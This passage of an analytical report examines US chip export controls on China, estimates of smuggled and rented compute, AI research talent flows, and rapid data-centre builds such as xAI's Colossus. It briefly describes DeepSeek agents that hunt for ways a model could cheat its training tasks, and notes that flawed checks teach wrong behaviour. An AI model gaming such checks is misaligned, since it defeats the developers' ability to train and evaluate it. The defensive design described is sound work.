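The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that promise into a rule on 15 January. Officials had been refusing nearly all applications for such chips, but would now review applications case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919. The TPP limit is more than four times that of 2022, but it still excludes Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000.

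To get a licence, an exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need. It may ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples of every shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The rule covers exports to users in China but not to Chinese companies elsewhere. Those exports are still refused by default, so a Chinese company that can buy H200s for use in Shenzhen could be refused the same chips in Singapore.

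### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could still rent computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling it was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. So data centres for Chinese customers went up across Southeast Asia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

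BIS published a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. The threshold equals 758 H100s, by the calculation in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks. This is only about half a percent of the reference cluster, so the rule restricts ordinary commercial rental as well as frontier training. There is a narrow exception for systems that recommend products or videos.

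Enforcement depends on suppliers knowing who their customers' customers are. A supplier must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns each one. If the data centre declines to provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned recipients whose suppliers report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies.

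Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reported that the rule had already largely cut off Chinese laboratories from newer chips, which was premature unless many providers have stopped serving them before the deadline.

The rule apparently still lets Chinese companies rent chips installed in the United States, because those chips have not been exported. Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google. The rule may be open to legal challenge. BIS earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it thought it lacked that authority. It now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main user is a Chinese company.

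### Licensed purchases: approvals and deliveries

Companies applied to sell 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures in November. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

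An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the approvals amounted to between 0.9 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is about twice what ChinaTalk estimates China had bought legally from foreign companies by then.

Few of the approved chips arrived. The committee's records mark several of the largest orders as approved but "not shipped" (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that exports of H200s had been "minimal" (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). ByteDance and Tencent later received about 10,000 each, together about 2.3% of the number approved.

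Beijing caused much of the shortfall. Tom's Hardware describes a parallel licensing system in which China's National Development and Reform Commission approves each purchase and makes companies keep most of their US-approved chips outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November (*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

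That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, for all chips of the H200's generation. That would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, the H100 price implied by Epoch AI's smuggling data. Either most of the Hong Kong stock had not yet been sold, or the count is too high.

On 17 November, Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. As of early December, a Chinese buyer may have a valid American licence but no one to buy the chips from.

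### How many chips China has

ChinaTalk's count is the most detailed public attempt to add up all four channels. The last column gives the main evidence for each.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts, sales estimates |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation from reported cases |
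| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports, sales estimates |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation from known projects |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The total is about 19 times the reference cluster, but it covers all of a country's companies, universities and ministries, and the computing they use to run AI models as well as train them. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as ChinaTalk estimates are inside China.

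Estimates of China's legal chip imports are the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. About 1.5 million H20s supplied nearly half of the legally imported computing power. H100 equivalents are an imperfect measure of the H20, which ChinaTalk thinks may be better than the H100 for inference.

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the more powerful 910Cs. Alibaba's chip division, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin each made far less. These figures are based on the makers' advertised speeds, and outsiders have not thoroughly tested the chips in large clusters. DeepSeek reportedly failed several times to train a model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia chips.

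The "domestic" count may also include chips made abroad. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argued in a letter that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it illegally procured from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that he predicted Huawei's next product would be a step backwards once it had to rely on Chinese factories. If he is right, part of the 904,000 came from foreign factories that Huawei can no longer use, and past output is a poor guide to future output. Epoch AI puts Huawei's production in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

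Rented capacity is the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk began with known projects, such as ByteDance's use of an Oracle cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, added ranges for data centres elsewhere, and multiplied the total to account for unreported capacity. The four big American cloud companies would not say how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

A cluster's chips need fast links to one another, but not to the engineer who started the run. The delay in communicating with distant data centres is therefore an unconvincing reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk gives this reason, and a commenter on the article objected to it in much the same way. White House adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. A better reason for caution is that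 the million or so chips are spread over many sites and owners.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, some of it may be luck. The commenter also cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside the country, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

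### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It estimates the flow at both the supplying and receiving ends.

The export-side estimate starts with chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts that figure down because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and up because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. The median assumption is that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a rate drawn partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

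The estimate for sales inside China, about 700,000, multiplies the number of vendors that reporters had found by the volume each was likely to handle, then allows for buyers who bypass the vendors. The final estimate averages random draws from the two distributions, with more weight on the export side.

The calculation depends most on the detection rate. Known cases would make up most of the total if the rate were 80%, but only a small part if it were 10%. Epoch AI acknowledges that it cannot tell from the evidence which figure is closer to the truth.

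Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on the list of allegations. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages imply that most did. The case has not been proved in court. In the other case, journalists found that the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled, and its model allows for none having been.

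Other estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure and added its own estimate for 2025, for a total of 378,000. Epoch AI's count of 466,000 is 23% higher, but its estimate of total computing power is 47% higher because it assumes more chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The estimates are not fully independent, since Epoch AI's model of sales inside China also borrows from Grunewald and Fist.

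A single case can shift these numbers a lot. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Supermicro charges became public.

Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed. In December 2025, it said that a report of DeepSeek training on smuggled chips "seems far-fetched". On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes him attributing the leak to "our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law.

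Senators pressed Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Megaspeed, partly because of his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Huang said that Nvidia had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was investigating, as is the Justice Department. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed obstructed its inspections. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* dates the halt to June 2025 and adds that Huang promised new tracking software. His testimony confirms that chips are leaking, but he gave no figure that would narrow the estimates.

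Despite their differences, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI give similar estimates of the total computing power inside China. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about a third of its total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. Published totals vary widely, mainly because they count different chips. For example, one estimate puts China's share of world computing power at 5%, excluding smuggled and rented chips, and another that includes both puts it at about 14%.

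### Whether the controls slow China

Huang has long argued that the controls have not held Chinese AI back and that they help Chinese chipmakers by removing their main competitor. President Trump justified the H200 sales similarly, saying they would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Moolenaar answers that total computing power drives progress, so selling China good chips gives it the computing power it lacks.

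Demand does not seem to limit Chinese chipmakers at present. If the leaked transcript is genuine, Huawei already has far more orders than chips, and Liang expects the shortage to last about three years. Extra customers would not give SMIC access to ASML's best machines or Huawei access to Korean memory. Without Nvidia as a competitor, Chinese chipmakers do gain revenue to invest and engineers who learn to work with their chips, which could matter a good deal by 2030. Huawei said in September 2026 that its next chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. That is some evidence for Huang's view, though Huawei may not meet that date.

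Beijing has weakened the case for selling American chips to China by restricting imports of both the H20 and the H200 to protect its own industry. The sales were meant to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but Beijing would probably support Huawei whatever Washington allowed. The sales could still have helped China substantially in the short term. If all the approved chips had been delivered, they would have added about as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates China has produced domestically so far.

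Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes a compromise proposed by Moolenaar, under which American companies could sell chips slightly better than the best that China can make in quantity. The limit would rise as Chinese chips improve. This would let Nvidia compete without giving China much that it could not make for itself, but it would require a reliable estimate of Chinese production, which has been in dispute.

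The best measure of results is the lag between Chinese and American models. In January 2026, Epoch AI compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks and found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

Catching up takes less computing power than leading, so the short lag of seven months supports Huang less than it first appears to. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer that reaches a given level seven months late needs only about 53% of the computing power the leader used. China has enough chips for several training runs of that size. A shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many users it can serve, and comparing each side's best models measures neither. The lag also doesn't show how far ahead Chinese laboratories would be without controls.

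The controls have also been evaded, so a short lag is weak evidence of what strict controls would do. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a recent study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest training on Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company may legally import. If so, some of the best Chinese models are better evidence of evasion than of success with permitted hardware. But the lag also depends on factors other than chips. China's share of world computing power has fallen, yet its models have stayed within about a year of the frontier. Better methods explain part of this, and Washington says that training on the outputs of American models does too.

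The November 2026 rule should be a better test, because it targets the largest of the four channels when licensed sales have stopped. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". If he is right and the rule holds, the lag should lengthen during 2027 as American laboratories move to newer chips. If the lag does not lengthen, Huang's claim that controls make little difference will be much harder to dismiss.

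## Researchers and engineers

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier partly through better methods, which people have to find and make work on a real cluster.

### What people contribute

Most R&D compute goes into work other than the final training run, and researchers decide how to use it. Testing every idea at full size would take too much compute, so a team trains a series of small models, measures how the results change with size, and extrapolates to full size.

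It is hard to know which early results will matter in the finished model. DeepSeek's report on its September 2026 model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives an example. The team first trained the model's image-processing component on about 47 billion image-caption pairs. Higher-resolution images gave notable gains at this stage but added little to the finished model, so the team capped images at 224 pixels a side to save computation.

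Engineers also have to keep the run going. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, or one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, the reference cluster of 146,000 H100s would stop about every 20 minutes. Meta's engineers had automated most of the recovery and had to do significant manual work only three times.

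Training can also go wrong when all the chips are working, because a few bad updates can throw the weights off. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper on the company's April model, describes two fixes that the team credits with preventing this. One changes how the model routes tokens among its sub-networks, and the other caps some of the values it calculates. The team concedes that it does not understand well why they work. It kept the cap for V4.1-Flash, which it trained on 45 trillion tokens "with no instability". Outsiders can copy a published fix, but without a theory of why it works, engineers can learn only from experience when it will fail.

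Skilled people may now make the most difference by working on data. DeepSeek used no new algorithms to post-train V4.1-Flash and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to better training tasks and environments. Each task combines a problem, a software environment to solve it in, and a way of checking the answer. If the check rejects correct answers, or a stray file reveals the solution, the model learns the wrong behavior.

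This kind of work can save a lot of computation, which makes good researchers especially valuable to a developer that is short of chips. V4.1-Flash uses at most 16 billion weights per token, compared with 49 billion for the larger V4-Pro. In DeepSeek's own tests of the two models before post-training, V4.1-Flash came close to V4-Pro on most benchmarks and beat it on several, though it did much worse on a test of factual recall (42% against 55%). By the 6 × N × D rule, pretraining V4.1-Flash took about 4.3×10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the reference run. DeepSeek credits better data for part of this efficiency and a new architecture for much of the rest.

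DeepSeek publishes more than most developers, including learning rates, batch sizes and the number of layers. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that companies that release open-weight models generally keep back the training data, the software that prepares it and the training code. The leading American developers disclose far less. A latecomer can spend compute rediscovering what these developers know, or hire someone who already knows it.

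### How large the teams are

The author list of a technical report is the best public guide to the size of the team. DeepSeek lists 270 people under research and engineering for V4 and 465 for V4.1-Flash, five months later. The company is probably growing fast, but it may also be crediting a larger share of its staff.

OpenAI credited about 280 people for GPT-4 in 2023, Meta more than 500 for Llama 3 in 2024, and Google about 3,300 for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. These lists are not directly comparable. Google's presumably includes many people who work on infrastructure and products, and some people on any of the lists may have worked on the model for only a few weeks.

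A few hundred people are evidently enough to train a model near the frontier. Any large industrial country has many times that number of computer scientists, but few of them have worked on a run with tens of thousands of chips. Three hundred people at $1 million a year each would cost $300 million, less than half the cost of renting the computing for the reference run, so companies can afford to bid very high for the few people they think will make their chips more productive.

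### Where researchers come from and where they go

The main recent studies seem to disagree about whether Chinese researchers who train in the United States stay there. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in sampling.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with a sample of 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and tracked the 100 who had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Among those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

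*Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five main papers. In June 2026, Zegart and Johnston published an update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, that covers seven papers and 356 authors. They found affiliations for 271 of the 356, and 145 of those (53.5%) had never had an affiliation outside China. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

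Zegart and Johnston see the return of researchers from America as a failure to retain them. Their sample can't show that, because a Chinese graduate who trained in America and then joined Google would not normally appear on a DeepSeek paper. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is much better suited to the question, although it consists of conference authors, many of whom have never worked on a frontier model. Zegart and Johnston also found that longer stays in America did not make people less likely to return to China, but only 13 authors had spent five or more years there, which is too few to establish much.

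Their study is more informative about how much a Chinese developer depends on foreign training. Between 41% and 65% of DeepSeek authors have had purely Chinese careers, depending on how many of the 85 authors without known affiliations belong in that group. Even at the lower figure, a large part of the team learned its trade in China. But only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers are known to have had purely Chinese careers, so foreign experience may be more common in the core of the team than outside it.

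A few returnees can also matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are now among the strongest open-weight models.

The United States has more reason to worry about new arrivals. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. More graduates of Chinese universities were staying in China, but America also came to rely more on those who left. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, up from 27% in Sheehan and Zhuang's figures for 2019. China could keep more of its graduates while America relied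 more on them because China was producing many more researchers.

### Meta's attempt to buy a team

Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is the best test so far of whether a company can buy a frontier team. Meta already had money and chips, but its Llama 4 models had disappointed users that April. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work. The price was well above the $8 billion cost of the reference cluster, although Meta got the stake as well as Wang. It then set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple.

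Most of what is known about Meta's pay for individuals comes from press reports and rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted an offer of about $250 million over four years.

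Some recruits soon left, including at least two who went back to OpenAI within weeks. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, mostly outside the newly hired group, and in November its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, announced that he was leaving to start a company. The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, ten months after the Scale deal.

Meta assembled a working team in less than a year, but it has not overtaken the companies it hired from. Nobody can tell how much of its recovery came from the recruits, because it was also spending far more on data centres. The result is not encouraging for a government that wants to do the same, because some recruits left within weeks even though Meta could offer them a very large cluster, shares in a rich company and colleagues of similar standing.

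### Travel limits and visas

China has been tightening restrictions on foreign travel by its top AI talent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some top AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September, the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】彭博：中國升級頂尖AI人才海外出行限制，配偶子女也受限* (2026). New border rules also allow exit bans on citizens whose illegal activities threaten national or industrial security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026).

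Outsiders can't measure the effect of these limits, because the authorities apply them person by person and the reports rely on unnamed sources. The clearest case is Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. While officials investigated its $2 billion sale to Meta, they reportedly barred two of its co-founders from leaving China, and Beijing later demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

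DeepSeek's author lists are weak evidence of how many people leave. They mark ten of the 270 researchers and engineers on V4 as having left, and nine of the 465 on V4.1-Flash. Seven of those nine were still on the staff in April. The lists do not show where they went, and they omit anyone who left before contributing. The restrictions on going abroad could backfire, since an ambitious engineer may leave the country before becoming important enough to need permission.

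Beijing wants to control know-how as well as the people who have it. In October 2026 it proposed requiring licences to export the weights, source code and training methods of models that used at least 10^26 FLOP, have at least 2 trillion weights or rank among the world's best. Knowledge already in the public domain would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives developers a reason to rush out new models before the rule becomes final. Companies already have to register such exports, but the licence requirement was still a proposal in October, so it has no effects to measure.

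American restrictions have done little to drive out Chinese researchers already in the United States. From 2018 these researchers faced visa delays, proposals to ban Chinese students, and prosecutions, which often collapsed. Yet 87% of those in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample stayed, close to the long-run rate of about 90% for Chinese doctoral students.

The effect on newcomers is probably larger. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The H-1B is the main work visa for foreign engineers. A company that pays its researchers millions can afford the fee more easily than a university or a start-up. American universities enrolled 17% fewer new international students that autumn than the year before, according to a survey by the Institute of International Education. The survey covers every subject, and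 the drop reflects visa delays and other deterrents more than the fee, because most of the students had made their plans before the fee existed.

Other countries have tried to benefit. Since October 2025 China has offered young science and technology graduates a K visa that doesn't require an employer's sponsorship. Britain announced a £54 million fund meant to attract 60 to 80 researchers across all the sciences, and Canada promised a faster route for H-1B holders. None of the three countries appears to have published how many experienced AI researchers it has gained. Such schemes are unlikely to supply a whole frontier team, but they could bring in the few people who have run large training jobs.

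### Whether AI systems can replace researchers

A state or firm that is short of researchers could in principle use AI systems instead. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led, and because it sells Claude, it has a commercial interest in a high figure.

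In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who judged the results, rejected both. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

The two findings are compatible. Much of Anthropic's work is programming, testing and data preparation, which a model can lead without good judgment about open questions. The study tested that judgment directly, but its two cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5, by August. Together, the findings suggest that AI systems are replacing engineering labour faster than they are replacing the people who choose experiments and can tell when a result is wrong.

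DeepSeek used AI agents to build programming tasks for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. One agent picks a software project and designs a task, another sets it up, several more try to solve it, and another looks for flaws and ways to cheat. A repair agent then fixes what it can. The agents do much of what people used to do by hand, but DeepSeek's staff designed the system, and they describe the model's ability to construct its own tasks as "far from perfect".

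Taken at face value, Anthropic's figure would mean that 26% of a team's work took no human time, so 270 people could do the work of about 365. The real gain is smaller because people have to supervise the agents and check their output. That gain would help a team of DeepSeek's size, but a state or firm without a team would still have to build one.

If AI agents keep taking over more of the work of researchers and engineers, chips should matter more, because the agents run on accelerators and can propose and program more experiments than a laboratory has the computing power to run. This shift is already under way in engineering. The evidence does not yet show that chips can make up for a lack of people with research judgment, and that judgment may become more valuable as agents produce more results to sift through.

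A latecomer short of researchers could use AI agents instead, running open-weight models on its own chips. But the strongest agents belong to American companies, which can cut off its access, so relying on those agents would make it dependent on the developers it is trying to catch up with.

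## Rapid independent development

A developer that wants frontier training capacity quickly and under its own control must secure money, a site, electricity, chips and a network, assemble a team, and carry out trial runs and a main run. Extra money greatly shortens some of these steps. Others have to wait for earlier ones to finish, and they determine how long the build takes.

### The order of a fast build

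| Step | What it has to wait for | What speeds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A rich owner or willing lenders | A guarantor |
| Site | Money | An existing building |
| Power | Site, permits, equipment | Gas turbines and batteries on site |
| Chips | Money, a place in the supplier's queue | Ordering before the building is ready |
| Network | Building and chips | More installers |
| Team | Money | High pay |
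| Trial runs | Team and some chips | Rented chips |
| Main run | Trial runs and a working cluster | More chips, up to a point |

Electricity is usually the slowest input to secure. The head of a cloud company told the Wall Street Journal in the spring of 2026 that the power available through that year was "already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026). A plot with a large grid connection is therefore worth far more than land without one. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that Anthropic gets around the shortage by using sites from several developers at once. Three of them, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, began as bitcoin miners.

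A builder can order chips during construction but has little reason to take delivery before it can power and cool them, because chips lose value in storage. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. It assumes a longer gap if cooling or power equipment is still missing. For the large American sites it tracked in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power.

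Researchers can start on rented chips before the data center is built. But each round of trial runs depends on the results of the last, so doubling the chips does not halve the time they take. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) suggests that this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and human effort than expected.

The stages of training also have to run in sequence, because each starts from the weights the last one produced. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company first extended Grok 4.6's main training with extra data, then trained the model on worked examples that its predecessor had generated, and then began reinforcement learning.

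A developer with a team, a tested recipe and chips on order could in principle go from an empty building to a finished model in about nine months, and one company has done it in roughly that time. Building the cluster would take four months, a 100-day training run a little over three, and post-training the rest.

### xAI and Colossus

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. The company released Grok 3, its first model to rank among the best in the world, 23 months later, in February 2025. It spent more than half that time hiring a team and training smaller models, largely on rented chips, before it started building a large cluster of its own.

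Work on that cluster, Colossus, began in Memphis, Tennessee, in May 2024. xAI claims in *Our gigafactory of compute* that others had told it to expect the project to take 24 months. It finished the first phase in 122 days and later doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Including the time between the two phases, the cluster reached full size 276 days after work began. According to Berg and Ho, 16 months is normally considered very impressive for such a project.

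xAI saved time on the building by taking over a disused appliance factory. It saved time on power by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, which draws on the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, describes how the company used a loophole in the Clean Air Act to run up to 35 turbines for a year without a permit. In 2025 regulators allowed it to operate 15 of them until 2027.

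The company did the same on a larger scale at Colossus 2, which it started in March 2025 and has since extended across the state line into Southaven, Mississippi. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* mentions seven 35 MW turbines (245 MW in total) and Tesla batteries to smooth peaks in demand. It adds that xAI ordered another power plant from abroad because it could not get enough capacity in the United States.

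The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges in a lawsuit that the company illegally installed 57 turbines in Southaven. The Justice Department tried to block the suit, but a court has let it continue. Mississippi's environmental regulator is also seeking about $6.1 million because the company started earthworks before its permit covered them. Renting the reference cluster for a day would cost more, about $7 million at $2 per chip-hour, so fines of this size give a developer in a hurry little reason to wait. An order to switch off the turbines would be much more serious.

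Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was running at 1 GW, but satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 MW. By September its IT power had reached about 946 MW. According to Epoch AI's data, the site had only half its present computing power in April, so it probably passed 1 GW of total power, including cooling, around mid-2026. That would be about 16 months after work began, compared with the 12 xAI had projected, but still close to the fast end of Epoch's range.

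Others are now building at a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, ahead at 1,037 MW of IT power. The ranking is unreliable because about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Colossus 2 still leads in computing power. Epoch AI counted 1.11 million H100-equivalents there in early November, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), and other counts reach 1.5 million.

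The models have not kept the same lead. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an index that combines several benchmarks, two points behind Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Artificial Analysis then revised the index, and on the new scale Grok 4.7 scored 46 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. In November Musk conceded that the next version, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but gave no test results. The 12-point gap is a poor result for a company with the largest single cluster in the world, though it may not last, since scores change quickly (Grok 4.6 had gained five points on its predecessor in about a month).

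Part of the explanation is that a larger training run does not guarantee a better model. *Power & grid demand*, a data page that republishes estimates from Epoch AI, lists GPT-5 at about 6×10^25 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4. It used roughly an eighth of Grok 4's training compute and was at least as capable on most tests.

A company can also have the largest site without having the most chips overall. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used almost three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, so it could run far more experiments.

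Speed may also have made the first Colossus less useful. xAI filled it with whatever Nvidia chips it could get at the time, and a training run that combines different generations of chips tends to go only as fast as the slowest. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* argues that the mixture made Colossus unsuitable for training Grok, but that can't be entirely right, because xAI trained Grok 3 there.

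In May 2026, xAI leased all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips and 300 MW, to its competitor Anthropic. Musk explained that training had already moved to Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and the programming-tool company Cursor also use parts of Colossus 2. The simplest reading is that xAI learned to build clusters faster than it learned to use them, and needed the rental income.

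Work on data and software used up some of the time saved by building the data centre quickly. Musk said that engineers had spent considerable time cleaning the examples used to fine-tune Grok 4.8, and had rewritten the software for reinforcement learning and inference. This work depends on skilled people, and a company still has to wait for it even if it finishes its data centre in four months.

### What Meta's spending bought

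Meta's capital expenditures were $72.2 billion in 2025, the year it released Llama 4, and it expects them to be $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 (Meta, 2026). These sums also pay for computing for its advertising and social networks.

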